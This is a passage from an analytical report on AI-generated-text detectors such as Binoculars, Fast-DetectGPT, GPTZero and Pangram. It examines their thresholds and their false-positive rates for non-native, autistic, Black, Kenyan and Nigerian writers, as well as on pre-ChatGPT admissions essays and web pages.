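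Expected surprise is useful here as a yardstick. A program can compare how surprising the writer's words were with how surprising a language model's own choices would have been at the same points in the text. Hans and colleagues' detector, Binoculars, does this with two closely related models, by default Falcon-7B-Instruct and Falcon-7B:

1. It measures the text's entropy H under Falcon-7B-Instruct.
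2. At each position i, it takes the probability pᵢ(v) that Falcon-7B gives to every possible next token v, and the probability qᵢ(v) that Falcon-7B-Instruct gives to the same token. It then computes the average surprise under the second model if the first had chosen the tokens:

   X = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σᵥ pᵢ(v) log qᵢ(v).

3. It divides one by the other: B = H / X.

Human texts have an average ratio of about 1, and Binoculars flags a text if its ratio is below 0.901. Hans and colleagues chose this threshold using several collections of human and machine text. A GPT-4 passage about the capybara had a high entropy of 2.20, but the expected surprise was about 3.0, so the ratio was 0.73 and Binoculars correctly flagged it. In tests by Hans and colleagues, Binoculars caught more than 90 percent of ChatGPT's texts at a false positive rate of 0.01 percent.

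Fast-DetectGPT makes almost the same comparison by subtracting:

1. At each position, it draws 10,000 alternative tokens from a language model, given the words that actually came before.
2. It computes the log-probability of the real text, log p(x), and of the alternatives, which have mean μ and standard deviation σ.
3. It calculates the *curvature*, d = (log p(x) − μ) / σ.

The numerator of that fraction is the text's total expected surprise minus its total actual surprise. A large positive value means the writer kept choosing more likely words than a random draw from the model would have. Bao and colleagues found that machine text usually scores around 3 and human text around 0. They reason that a language model reproduces the shared habits of many writers, while a single person chooses words to express a particular meaning.

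Both detectors remain standard points of comparison. *SPADE* (2026), from November, runs them with newer pairs of models from the Llama and Qwen families.

### Detectors trained on examples

The three trained detectors learned their reference models from labeled texts. OpenAI built the oldest by training the language model RoBERTa to recognize the output of GPT-2, and *Style as a Confound* calls the detector RoBERTa as well. RADAR's developers trained it against a second program that paraphrased AI text to evade detection. In its *RADAR Model Card*, TrustSafeAI asks users to validate a result further before using it as evidence.

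The third, MAGE, was trained on ten collections of human writing and the output of 27 language models. *MAGE* (2023) reports that when the researchers left one kind of writing out of the training data, the detector wrongly flagged 62 percent of the human texts of that kind. It still rated a random machine text as more likely to be machine-written than a random human one 93 percent of the time, so it could tell the two apart fairly well, but its cutoff was in the wrong place. Using 0.1 percent of the data from the new kind of writing largely fixed the problem.

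### How many documents each detector flagged

The first two columns of figures below show the percentage of drafts and edited versions from 2018 to 2022 that each detector flagged. The last column comes from *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), which ran some of the same detectors on 14,971 human texts, including news stories, scientific abstracts, recipes, poems and Reddit posts. Both studies flagged anything that scored above 0.5.

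| Detector | Drafts | Edited versions | RAID's human texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 99.8 | 99.9 | – |
| GLTR | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.3 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2 | 31.6 | 23.2 |
| Binoculars | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| RoBERTa | 93.1 | 93.9 | 6.6 |
| MAGE | 16.7 | 7.6 | – |
| RADAR | 88.3 | 86.4 | 3.5 |

Of the six detectors not shown, log-rank and the "entropy" detector flagged essentially every draft, LastDE+ flagged 19.9 percent, and the other three flagged less than 1 percent each. A draft run through all 13 would almost certainly have been flagged by several detectors and passed by several others.

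### Where the cut-off falls

These percentages depend as much on the cut-off as on the detectors. Most raw scores don't run from 0 to 1, so *Style as a Confound* converted them to that scale with a formula for each detector. It deliberately did not adjust the cut-off to suit each detector, and it warns that the absolute rates depend on this choice.

The log-likelihood detector flags any text with a converted score above 0.5, which corresponds to an average surprise below 5, or a perplexity below 148. Human texts in RAID had an average perplexity of 21 under GPT-2 XL, and no group of human texts in the Czech study had an average surprise above 3.5. The detector will therefore flag nearly all ordinary English prose. The average draft scored 0.981, which corresponds to a perplexity of roughly 21, so by this measure the drafts were about as predictable as other human writing. The 99.8 percent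 figure results from the cut-off and is not evidence that non-native academic prose looks especially machine-made.

A better cut-off can partly fix such a detector. Dugan and colleagues raised GLTR's cut-off until it flagged only 5 percent of human texts, which required values between 0.73 and 0.86 depending on the kind of writing. At those settings it still caught 63 percent of machine texts.

Fast-DetectGPT's cut-off of 0.5 corresponds to a curvature of zero, and Bao and colleagues found that human texts center at about zero. If the drafts had centered exactly there, the detector would have flagged about half of them. By contrast, Bao and colleagues report catching 80 percent of ChatGPT's texts while misidentifying 1 percent of human ones. A journal that ran the same program with the editing study's cut-off would wrongly flag 25 times as many authors.

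The zero for Binoculars is harder to interpret. A low ratio indicates machine text, so a program has to reverse the sign before treating a high score as suspicious. *CrisisFake* (2026), a study of social-media posts about disasters, does this explicitly, but the formula printed in *Style as a Confound* does not. As written, it flags texts with a ratio above 1, the ones that look most human. If the researchers' program used that formula, it would also have missed almost all machine text. The drafts' average score of 0.384 would then correspond to a ratio of about 0.91, just above the 0.901 threshold below which Binoculars normally flags a text, so the usual rule might have flagged a large share of them. But the error may be only in the printed formula, in which case the drafts had an average ratio of about 1.09, well above the threshold.

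RAID provides better evidence for Binoculars. Among its eight free detectors, Binoculars caught the most machine text, 80 percent, when each had a false positive rate of 5 percent. That required a cut-off of only 0.08 to 0.10 on RAID's scale, so the zero at 0.5 reflects a very strict setting. But Binoculars caught only 0.1 percent of the news articles that one model, Mistral, wrote by choosing words at random from its predictions with a penalty for repeating itself.

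Cut-offs can't explain the results for RoBERTa and RADAR, because both studies used their scores without conversion. RoBERTa flagged 93.1 percent of the drafts but only 6.6 percent of RAID's human texts. Scientific writing alone doesn't account for the gap, since a cut-off of 0.055 was enough to hold RoBERTa's false positives on RAID's abstracts to 5 percent. Other differences between the drafts and those abstracts, such as language errors or length, may have affected the detector. A simpler explanation is that the labels were swapped. The published RoBERTa model gives two probabilities, first "fake" and then "real", and a program that used the second as the AI score would turn a false positive rate of 6.9 percent into 93.1 percent. This is only a conjecture, but 6.9 percent is very close to RAID's 6.6 percent.

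RAID also shows that trained detectors may need very different cut-offs for different kinds of writing. To keep false positives at 5 percent, RoBERTa needed a cut-off of 0.03 for news and 0.998 for poetry, while RADAR needed 0.02 for recipes and 0.997 for film reviews. *Reliably Bounding False Positives* (2025) proposes using only human texts to set a separate cut-off for each text length, so that the expected share of human texts flagged stays below a chosen limit. The limit holds only if later texts resemble the ones used to set the cut-offs. An editor who set them using native speakers' published papers could not count on the limit holding for non-native speakers' drafts.

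### The same edits moved scores in opposite directions

The paired comparison depends less on these choices, because the same rule applies to both versions of a document. After editing, the share of pre-ChatGPT documents flagged rose by 6.4 percentage points with Fast-DetectGPT and 7.4 points with LastDE+. With MAGE it fell by 9.1 points, which cut false positives by more than half. Paying for editing would have made an author more likely to be accused at a journal that used Fast-DetectGPT, and less likely at one that used MAGE.

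The probability-based results fit the Czech finding that errors make text less predictable, since editors remove errors. The four detectors that use probabilities directly also gave edited versions slightly higher scores, although they had already flagged nearly every draft. MAGE's scores may differ because some of the 27 models in its training data were small and wrote clumsily, so it could have learned to classify clumsy English as machine-written, though the study did not test this.

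The shifts generally grew with the amount of editing. The researchers divided the documents into five equal groups by how much the editor had changed. MAGE's average score fell by 0.03 in the least-edited group and by 0.21 in the most-edited one. Fast-DetectGPT's rose by 0.025 and 0.055 in the same groups, with a small dip in between. This pattern suggests that the edits themselves caused the shifts, but the amount of editing explains at most about 4 percent of the variation in any detector's shifts, and for Fast-DetectGPT the correlation is close to zero (0.026). Fast-DetectGPT's score rose noticeably even with light editing, so part of the rise may come from something other than wording, such as invisible spaces, which changed a detector's results in the Czech study.

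The size of the shifts is less certain than their direction. The study's appendix gives a second set of rates for the same years, in which MAGE's false positive rate falls by 13.0 points, from 21.9 to 8.9 percent, and Fast-DetectGPT's rises by 5.4 points. The cut-off affects the share of documents flagged, though not whether a given document's score goes up or down, so the paper is only partly right that the paired differences don't depend on it. For example, a detector that already flags 99.8 percent of drafts can flag very few more. If the program read a trained detector's labels the wrong way round, the direction of that detector's shift would also be reversed.

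Hans and colleagues found no effect in a smaller comparison of the same kind. They ran Binoculars on essays that learners of English had posted on a web forum and on versions with corrected grammar. It classified 99.67 percent of each set as human, and the two sets of scores overlapped almost completely. Correcting grammar changes a text less than professional editing does, so the results of the two comparisons are compatible. Binoculars, like the ETS detectors, did not show the high false positive rate found with the TOEFL essays.

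Editing had much weaker effects on documents from 2023 to 2025, with MAGE's average shift shrinking from −0.130 to −0.031. The researchers suggest that writing in general has become more polished. Some clients may also have had a chatbot correct their drafts before ordering an edit, which would have left the editor less to fix. If so, the later drafts can't serve as control data.

### What the pairs say about style and authorship

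The author and content stay the same within each pair, so a change in score must come from the edits or from how the files were prepared. The study is therefore strong evidence that style can change a detector's score even when no machine wrote the text. It is less clear that the changes are large enough to matter, because even trivial differences are statistically significant with more than 100,000 pairs, and the researchers judge the shifts practically important for only 7 of the 13 detectors.

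The study includes no AI-written texts, so the pairs can't show how well any detector separates human from machine writing. They also provide no sensitivity, which is needed to calculate a likelihood ratio for a flag. Nor do they show whether editing an AI-written paper would change its score in the same way. A control like *Beemo*'s collection of machine texts edited by experts would help answer that.

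All the drafts are by non-native speakers, so the study gives no false positive rate for native speakers for comparison. It also leaves out commercial detectors, which many universities use and which may behave differently. RoBERTa was trained on the output of a 2019 model, so its results are weak evidence of how commercial detectors perform.

Wordvice has a commercial interest in evidence that polished human writing can trigger detectors, since its clients pay for polishing and may have to defend the edited work. Not all the results favor its service, however, because editing made some detectors more likely to flag a client's work. A greater concern is that readers have to rely on Wordvice's own account of how its editors worked. If some editors used more software than the guidelines allowed, some of the shifts would reflect machine editing. That is less likely for the earlier years, before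 chatbots made rewriting easy.

### Texts that a language model has memorized

Some human texts look machine-made because they appear so often in the training data of language models. Developers train a model by adjusting it to give a high probability to each next word in that data. The US Constitution appears on so many web pages that a model can predict almost every word of it, and any detector that measures predictability will then score the text as likely machine-written.

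Comparing actual with expected surprise doesn't solve this, because a memorized text follows the model's most probable word more often than the model's own random output would. Suppose that at every position a model gives the correct next word a probability of 0.9 and divides the remaining 0.1 equally among ten other words. A text that always continues with the most probable word has an average surprise of 0.11. A program drawing words from those probabilities would pick an unlikely one a tenth of the time, so the expected surprise is 0.56. The ratio is about 0.2, far below the level at which Binoculars flags a text.

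Hans and colleagues tested 11 well-known texts, and Binoculars flagged three of them. The table shows those three and three that passed.

| Text | Actual surprise | Expected surprise | Ratio | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Constitution | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.76 | Yes |
| "I have a dream" speech | 1.00 | 1.23 | 0.81 | Yes |
| Passage from the series *Cosmos* | 2.39 | 2.83 | 0.85 | Yes |
| Bob Dylan, "Blowin' in the Wind" | 1.12 | 1.22 | 0.92 | No |
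| *A Tale of Two Cities*, first chapter | 2.72 | 2.75 | 0.99 | No |
| Bob Dylan, "To Fall in Love with You" | 3.30 | 3.27 | 1.01 | No |

The two Dylan songs make the cause easier to see. Dylan wrote both but never released the second. The famous one is about as predictable as Martin Luther King's speech and narrowly avoids being flagged.

Hans and colleagues call these flags "fully consistent with a machine-text detector", because a language model is likely to produce memorized text even though a person wrote it. They say the flags could be acceptable or even useful in a plagiarism check, but undesirable for removing AI-generated text from training data, and they advise care when deploying the detector.

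The argument is coherent, but it changes what the detector's score means. A ratio of 0.76 shows that a language model could easily have produced the text, but an accuser needs to know whether one did. The Constitution's date rules that out, while a scientist with an unpublished draft has a harder time proving when and how it was written.

Memorization might have affected the editing study. If a client later published a paper, the published text would resemble the edited version more than the draft. A language model trained on that paper might then assign the edited version a slightly higher probability, raising its score on a probability-based detector for reasons unrelated to style. The effect is probably small, because models seldom memorize a text that appears only once or twice in their training data. Wordvice's admissions documents could be used to check, since few applicants publish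 their essays. If editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's scores as much for those documents as for scientific papers, memorization could not be the main cause.

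## Autistic writers and other groups who report being flagged

Wordvice knew that its clients were non-native English speakers, but no comparable archive identifies autistic writers, so the claim that AI detectors single them out has rested mostly on their own reports. Orion Newby's is one of them, and Chambers and Kelley (2026) retell several others in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*. A university professor accused of writing emails with AI attributed the accusation to being autistic, and said that other autistic people often have the same experience. An autistic student falsely accused by her professor pointed to the "formulaic" nature of her writing. Two writers, Gegg-Harrison and Quarterman, ran their own work through several detectors and got far more false positives than the vendors advertised. They suggested their neurodivergence (a broad term that covers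 autism and ADHD) as a possible reason, and students then contacted them with similar stories.

The usual explanation for why autistic writers report being flagged is based on clinical descriptions of autistic language as formal, rigid, repetitive and pedantic. Writing with these traits should be easy for a language model to predict. But most of the research behind these descriptions is on children's speech. Researchers also describe autistic language as idiosyncratic, with invented words and odd phrasing, which would make it harder to predict.

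### Sixty thousand Reddit posts

Chambers and Kelley tested the claim on about 60,000 Reddit posts. They labeled a post "likely autistic" if it came from one of 13 Reddit forums for autistic people. The comparison posts came from 12 popular forums where people also write long first-person accounts or ask for advice. They kept one post per user and dropped posts under 1,000 characters. They also removed comparison posts that mentioned autism or came from users who had posted in the autism forums, and tried to remove posts by autistic people's relatives from the "likely autistic" group.

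They ran every post through OpenAI's 2019 RoBERTa detector, which researchers also tried on the Wordvice documents. Posts by autistic writers were shorter on average, and the detector flagged short posts more often, so they repeated the test on posts cut to exactly 300 words.

| Test | Posts | Flagged, autism forums | Flagged, general forums | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original length | 59,947 | 1.9% | 1.5% | 1.25 (1.09–1.42) |
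| Exactly 300 words | 33,216 | 1.7% | 1.2% | 1.50 (1.24–1.81) |

The odds ratios come from a regression on the detector's score that adjusts for the post's date, word and sentence length, perplexity and burstiness. The first row also adjusts for post length. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors. Neither chance nor post length is likely to explain the gap.

Predictable wording does not explain the gap either. Perplexity and burstiness (here, variation in sentence length) were about the same in both groups, if anything slightly higher in the autism forums, and the gap remained after adjustment for both measures. Chambers and Kelley therefore found the difference that autistic writers had reported, but not the cause those writers had proposed.

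The subject of the posts might explain the difference in flag rates. People in the autism forums mostly write about autism, and the comparison group excluded posts that mention it. The same detector needs very different cut-offs for news and poetry, so a change of topic could plausibly change its flag rate by half a percentage point. Chambers and Kelley could have tested this better with the posts they threw out. Many people who post in autism forums also post elsewhere, and comparing their posts with other users' posts in the same general forums would have held the topic roughly constant.

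The labels are also uncertain, because some people in the autism forums are not autistic and some in the general forums are. Chambers and Kelley argue that the true gap may therefore be larger than the measured one. That is correct if the labels are the only problem, but the effect is limited. If a fifth of the posters in the autism forums were not autistic and a tenth of those in the general forums were, the true gap at 300 words would be about 0.7 percentage points instead of 0.5.

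A gap of half a percentage point would add five false flags for every 1,000 autistic writers. If a detector with these error rates caught 90 percent of AI-written texts, and one text in ten was AI-written, about 14 percent of its flags on autistic writers would be wrong, compared with 11 percent for everyone else. This disadvantage is real, but far too small to explain why several detectors repeatedly flag some writers' work.

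But those writers were probably dealing with newer products, and a result for a 2019 model is weak evidence about how those products perform. Chambers and Kelley briefly tried another free detector and got the same scores to two decimal places, so it may have been running OpenAI's model.

The closest evidence on newer detectors concerns disability in general. Basu and colleagues compared essays by American students with and without a recorded disability, but had no separate label for autism. Desklib correctly classified 81 percent of the disabled students' essays as human and 84 percent of the other students' essays. RADAR showed almost no gap. E5 correctly classified 19 percent of the disabled students' essays and 37 percent of the others, while ZipPy correctly classified 26 percent of the disabled students' essays and 15 percent of the others.

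### Black teenagers and false accusations

The evidence about Black students comes from a survey in which teens reported accusations by teachers. *The Dawn of the AI Era* (Madden, Calvin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 1,045 Americans aged 13 to 18, whom Ipsos surveyed in March and April 2024 for the nonprofit Common Sense Media. Among Black teens, 20 percent said a teacher had flagged their schoolwork as AI-generated when it was not, compared with 10 percent of Latino teens and 7 percent of white teens.

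The report's text describes the overall figure of 10 percent as a share of all teens, but the notes under its charts give a base of 771, which apparently leaves out students whose teachers had never mentioned AI. If Black teens made up the same share of that group as of the full sample, about 185 of them answered, and the margin of error on their 20 percent is roughly 6 points either way. The gap between Black and white teens is too large to be due to sampling error.

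The cause of the gap is much less clear. Before a teenager can report a false flag, a teacher has to examine the work, the teacher or a program has to find it suspicious, and the student has to hear about it and believe the finding is wrong. A racial difference at any of these steps would give the same survey result. About 70 percent of the flagged students said a teacher had put their work through detection software, but 27 percent said no teacher had. If the students were right, teachers made at least a quarter of these accusations without a detector.

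Students and teachers may also disagree about what counts as AI use. Black teens were more likely than white teens to say that a teacher had asked them to put their writing into an AI tool for help editing or organizing it (27 percent against 11 percent). A detector could correctly pick up such editing in an essay the student honestly regards as their own. Among teens who used generative AI, 59 percent of Black teens and 47 percent of white teens had used it for homework help.

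Madden and colleagues suggest that detection software, and the way teachers use it, may be widening existing racial gaps in school discipline. Tests of detectors on students' essays do not support the claim about the software. In Stowe and colleagues' comparison of 41,743 essays by American students in grades 6 to 12, most of the 16 detectors flagged Black students' essays less often than the rest, and essays by Asian and Pacific Islander students more often. Basu and colleagues also found no disadvantage for Black students' essays, but the two teams used overlapping essays and detectors, so their results are not independent. The table shows the percentage of human texts that each detector in Basu and colleagues' study classified as human.

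| Detector | Essays, Black students | Essays, white students | Short posts, African American English | Short posts, standard American English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desklib | 87 | 86 | 20 | 35 |
| E5 | 29 | 21 | 71 | 97 |
| RADAR | 66 | 65 | 52 | 72 |
| ZipPy | 21 | 17 | 98 | 99 |

The last two columns show a gap in the other direction, with all four detectors doing worse on posts in African American English than on those in standard English, three of them by 15 points or more. The African American English posts come from a different collection and are far shorter than the texts that detectors are built for. Still, a Black student who writes in dialect may face a risk that the essay results do not show.

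Race may also matter in combination with language. Seven of the detectors Stowe and colleagues tested flagged essays by non-white English learners significantly more often than other essays, but only one did so for white learners. Part of this difference comes from sample size. There were 9,443 essays by non-white learners and 1,221 by white learners, and a smaller group needs a bigger gap to reach significance.

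If software does not explain the survey result, teachers might. Stowe and colleagues found no significant bias in three people who judged essays without knowing who wrote them, but teachers usually do know. The three judges were also no better than chance, with accuracies between 45 and 53 percent. Experience may help, since Kirichenko cites five frequent users of language models who misjudged only one of 300 articles.

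In *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024) tested whether a writer's apparent identity affects suspicion of AI use. They showed online participants press releases by fictional freelancers and varied the names and photographs. Participants suspected Black freelancers of using AI 37.2 percent of the time and white ones 40.2 percent, a difference that was not significant. They suspected freelancers with East Asian names more often than white Americans (42.0 against 35.1 percent), but this difference was no longer significant once the analysis included writing style. Across all groups, participants were less willing to hire writers they suspected, with average willingness falling from about 75 out of 100 for the least suspected to about 40 for the most suspected.

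Strangers judging press releases are a poor substitute for teachers who have known a student for months and may already expect trouble from some of them. No study has recorded which essays teachers check, what the software reports and whom they then accuse, and without those records the cause of the survey gap remains unknown. The survey is also aging. In 2024, 40 percent of teens said they had used AI for school assignments, and by August 2026 the share using it for schoolwork was 7 in 10, according to Murphy (2026), in *Is AI Helping Kids Think or Thinking for Them?*

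### "Delve" and the English of Kenya and Nigeria

Some accusers rely on a list of words instead of software. In April 2024 the tech investor Paul Graham wrote that a cold email had used the word "delve", and called this a sign that ChatGPT had written it. The Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay reported that others added "robust", "safeguard", "foster", "harness" and "crucial". The head of one company said she was rejecting anything that contained a word on her list.

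Many Nigerians replied that these were ordinary words in their formal English. The journalist Ruona Meyer wrote that her brother, a postgraduate student, was accused of using ChatGPT and had to write a paragraph on the spot in class, which the detector still labeled likely AI. Farida Adamu said she had "watered down" her thesis to stop a detector from flagging it. Meyer's story comes closest to a confirmed false positive, since her brother apparently wrote the paragraph in front of the lecturer. But the story is secondhand and does not name the detector, and a single paragraph is shorter than the 300 words Turnitin requires.

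The fullest account from Kenya is Olang's *I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT*. A client returned a proposal Olang had worked on for days and asked for "a more human touch" because it sounded like ChatGPT. Olang traces the style to the composition paper in Kenya's primary-school leaving exam. Teachers trained pupils to open with a proverb, use impressive vocabulary, link their paragraphs and return to the proverb at the end. The resulting style includes the semicolons, dashes, balanced sentences and words such as "moreover" that self-appointed AI spotters now look for.

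The lists have some basis. Juzek and Ward, in *Why Does ChatGPT “Delve” So Much?*, identified 21 words whose increased use in scientific abstracts is probably due to language models. But how strongly such a word suggests AI use depends on who is writing. Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, counted pairs of neighboring words that included "delve". There were about 3 per million in a collection of American English, 12 in a collection of Nigerian English, and 49 in text by Meta's model Llama 3.1.

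The chance that a short email contains the word is roughly proportional to these rates, so the likelihood ratio for "delve" is about 16 when AI is compared with an American writer and about 4 when it is compared with a Nigerian one. If one email in ten is AI-written, finding the word raises the probability of AI use to 64 percent for the American but only to about 31 percent for the Nigerian. Graham's rule could therefore be reasonable for the Americans who write to him and wrong for most of the Nigerians.

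This is only an illustration, because the Nigerian figure is based on five word pairs. Each use of "delve" can appear in two pairs, so the five pairs may come from as few as three uses. Chooi considers the counts too small for strong conclusions.

Olang suggests that ChatGPT writes like Kenyans, rather than Kenyans writing like ChatGPT. In *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*, Willison summarizes a possible explanation from the journalist Alex Hern. AI companies pay workers in countries such as Nigeria to choose between a model's answers, and the workers may favor their own formal style. Chooi looked for this effect in two of Meta's models, one released before a large supplier of such work closed its platform in Nigeria and one released after. Training moved the earlier model's word pairs closer to Nigerian English and the later model's further away. This fits the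 theory, but Chooi had to infer that Meta used the supplier, and the two collections of English may differ in subject as well as style. Use of "delve" also rose about sixfold in the later model, which probably had no Nigerian raters, so such raters are probably not the only reason for the word's popularity.

None of this measures how often detectors flag Kenyan or Nigerian writers. Olang believes that the exam style is predictable and therefore looks generated to a detector. Its linking phrases may be predictable, but its showy vocabulary should make a detector that measures perplexity less likely to flag it, as richer word choices did for the TOEFL essays. Basu and colleagues compared single sentences in standard English with versions in youth slang, and three of their four detectors classified the standard versions as human more often. A word that makes a human reader suspicious, as Olang's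 accuser was, may therefore make a detector less likely to flag the text.

### What has been measured

Researchers have directly tested two of the claims about detectors. One 2019 model flags posts from autism forums slightly more often than posts from general forums, and most of the detectors tested do not flag Black students' school essays more often than white students'. The survey measured how often teenagers say a teacher has falsely accused them, which is evidence about how they are treated at school but not about how accurate the software is.

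The claim that current commercial detectors disproportionately flag autistic people is still based on testimony, and so is the claim that any detector disproportionately flags Kenyans and Nigerians who write formal English. Testimony is good evidence that false accusations happen, but it can't show how often, because people whose work isn't flagged have no reason to write about it. Kenya's old exam compositions, if anyone has kept them, would be suitable control data, because pupils wrote them by hand under supervision years before ChatGPT.

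## Trained detectors on old admissions essays and old web pages

In September and October 2026, two research teams published tests of current detectors on text that predates ChatGPT. The text came from old application essays kept by an American graduate school and from public web pages that the nonprofit Common Crawl has been copying since 2008. Most of the detectors came from GPTZero and Pangram, whose products now learn from labeled examples instead of measuring predictability. Their reference for natural writing is therefore a sample of human writing, and a writer's risk of a false flag depends on how well that sample covers writing like theirs.

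### How the two companies train their detectors

GPTZero collects public datasets of human and AI-written text and generates more AI text by prompting models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Staff then clean the data, because a neural network could otherwise learn to tell human and AI text apart by formatting. Adam, Cui and colleagues (2026) explain in *GPTZero* that the network classifies each document as human, AI or mixed. The AI class includes both text that a language model wrote and text that a person wrote and a model then polished.

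The mixed class is meant to separate how much of a document a machine wrote from the detector's confidence, since a single percentage can blur the two. GPTZero gives each document three probabilities, adjusts them in a final step that reduces false positives, and reports the most probable class with low, medium or high confidence. A document with adjusted probabilities of 45 percent AI, 40 percent human and 15 percent mixed would be labeled "AI", presumably with low confidence.

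Pangram retrains its detector on human texts that it wrongly flagged, a method Emi and Spero (2024) call "hard negative mining with synthetic mirrors" in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*. The company trains a first version, runs it on a large stock of human writing and collects the passages it flags. A language model then writes a counterpart to each passage on the same subject, and the company adds both to the training data and trains again. Because both texts in a pair have the same subject, the detector has to learn other differences. Emi and Spero report that this cut false positives by orders of magnitude for kinds of writing with plentiful data, such as reviews.

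Pangram scores a document in segments and combines the scores into one label. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) puts the latest version's false positive rate at 0.0041 percent, about 1 in 24,000, and the share of AI texts it misses at 0.34 percent.

Pangram and GPTZero each rank first in their own company's tests, and they don't always agree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared GPTZero with an earlier version of Pangram on 1,000 articles, 500 that Pangram had labeled AI and 500 that it had labeled human. With "mixed" counted as AI, the two detectors disagreed on 118 articles. GPTZero labeled 108 of those human after Pangram had labeled them AI.

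### Whose writing the sample leaves out

Pangram can find hard negatives only in human writing that it already has. GPTZero looks for gaps by letting users dispute results. Its staff sort the disputed documents into groups to find kinds of writing that the detector handles badly, then collect more examples of them. But job applicants may never see the result of an employer's check, so they may have no chance to dispute it. GPTZero also can't be sure that people who dispute results are honest.

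Evidence about detectors can be sparse in languages other than English. Adam and colleagues tested GPTZero on 1,100 human texts in 24 languages, about 46 per language. A detector that flagged none of 46 texts in a language could still have a false positive rate of 6 percent in that language.

According to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026), the documentation for Pangram 4.1 lists AI translations and reference sections as out of scope and warns of errors when software extracts text from a PDF. Anyone who tests a paper that a scholar wrote in Portuguese and translated with AI is therefore using the detector outside its stated limits, and so is a teacher who uploads a paper with its bibliography.

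These limits make good results on familiar material less reassuring. GPTZero reran its detector on Jabarian and Imas's 1,992 human passages and reported one false positive, the same number as Pangram. The passages came from reviews, blogs, news articles and novels, and GPTZero says it trains on all these kinds of writing.

GPTZero has argued in response to critics that a test result applies only to the version tested, because the company keeps updating its detector. That is a fair objection to old studies, whether they found high or low error rates.

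### Admissions essays from before ChatGPT

Application essays are a harder test than blog posts or news articles because applicants rarely publish them, so detector companies are unlikely to have trained on them. For *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Calvin Isley, Johann Gaebler and Sharad Goel obtained 7,462 applications to an American master's program in public policy from 2020 to 2025. Each applicant had to submit at least five essays, most 250 to 500 words long. The 2022 deadline fell one day after ChatGPT's release, so the researchers treated the essays from 2020 to 2022 as human. About 3,900 of the applicants applied in those three years, judging by the published standard errors.

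The researchers used GPTZero for their main results and Pangram as a check. The table gives each detector's lowest and highest yearly flag rates for 2020–2022, under stricter and looser rules for what counts as a flag. An applicant counts as flagged if at least one of their essays is flagged.

| What counts as a flag | Essays, 2020–22 | Applicants, 2020–22 | Applicants, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero "AI", high confidence | 0.1–0.3 | 0.5–1.4 | 56.1 |
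| GPTZero "AI", any confidence | 0.3–0.4 | 1.3–1.8 | 60.0 |
| GPTZero "AI" or "mixed", high confidence | 0.6–1.0 | 2.9–4.3 | 71.5 |
| GPTZero "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6 | 4.7–6.8 | 75.6 |
| Pangram "AI" | 0.0–0.1 | 0.2–0.5 | 45.9 |
| Pangram "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8 | 6.3–11.9 | 63.0 |

GPTZero flagged almost no old essays under the strictest rule. The share it flagged rose about tenfold when "mixed" labels and low-confidence results were counted, and Pangram's share rose by a larger factor when "mixed" labels were counted. One suspicious segment may be enough to make Pangram label a human essay "mixed", although the study did not test this. An admissions office that treats "mixed" as proof of cheating is in effect using a much less reliable detector than the company advertises.

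Under the strict rule, GPTZero flagged an average of 0.8 percent of applicants before ChatGPT and 56.1 percent in 2025. If its false positive rate has not changed, at most about 1 in 70 of its 2025 flags is wrong. Under the loosest GPTZero rule, the limit is about 1 in 13.

The false flags were also spread widely across applicants. In 2020, the loosest GPTZero rule flagged 1.4 percent of essays. If these errors were random, 6.8 percent of applicants with five essays would have had at least one flagged, and 6.4 percent actually did. Few applicants can therefore have had several essays flagged, which suggests that few people's ordinary style regularly set off the detector. But all the essays came from applicants to one selective program, so the result is weak evidence about people who write very differently.

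The researchers found no evidence that false positives were more common among international applicants or among people who had submitted scores from the TOEFL or IELTS English exams. This differs greatly from the 2023 result on TOEFL essays, but there were too few false positives to rule out a modest gap. If a fifth of the early applicants reported language scores, as in the whole sample, that would be about 800 people. At a rate of 0.8 percent, only about six of them would have been falsely flagged. Even if their true rate had been twice that of the other applicants, the difference would probably not have been statistically significant.

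Schools may also get worse results if they don't clean the essays first. Before scoring, the researchers removed headers, formatting marks and any essay questions that applicants had pasted into their files. Across all six years, this changed the labels of 1,015 essays, or 2.7 percent, and 865 of those went from AI to another label.

### Old web pages and a threshold that did not carry over

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested a free detector on a far wider range of writing. The researchers sampled 5,118,347 pages from 71 of Common Crawl's snapshots of the web, taken between January 2019 and August 2026. They kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text. They used the 30 snapshots from before 2022 as control data, assuming that AI-written pages were rare before then.

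The researchers scored every page with an open model from Pangram that is separate from the company's commercial product. They set its threshold for English so that it flagged 1 percent of human texts in a benchmark, and counted a page as flagged if the model classified it as AI-generated or AI-edited. They also ran Binoculars, which compares actual with expected surprise, on the pages that contained English. The table shows the percentage of control pages that each detector wrongly flagged.

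| Control pages | Open Pangram model | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| English only, all | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| English only, .com | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| English only, .gov | 3.4 | 4.7 |
| English only, .edu | 2.2 | 4.9 |
| English only, 500–900 characters | 3.7 | 6.9 |
| English only, 1,800 characters or more | 5.9 | 1.3 |
| English and another language | 28.5 | 2.8 |

The open Pangram model's false positive rate was four and a half times its target on English-only pages and more than 28 times on bilingual ones. The paper also gives rates of 9.0 to 12.9 percent on "English pages", depending on how central a site is in the web's link network. Those rates must include the bilingual pages, because the appendix gives 2.5 to 7.9 percent for English-only pages in the same groups.

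Common Crawl's language label covers the whole captured page, so a Swedish article with English menus can count as bilingual even if its author is not. The researchers judged such pages by a threshold they had set using only English texts. This may explain much of the 28.5 percent, but they did not test it.

False positives also clustered within websites, which the researchers took as a sign that the model was reacting to site templates and not to the writing. If a template sets off the detector, every page on that site may be wrongly flagged, however its author writes.

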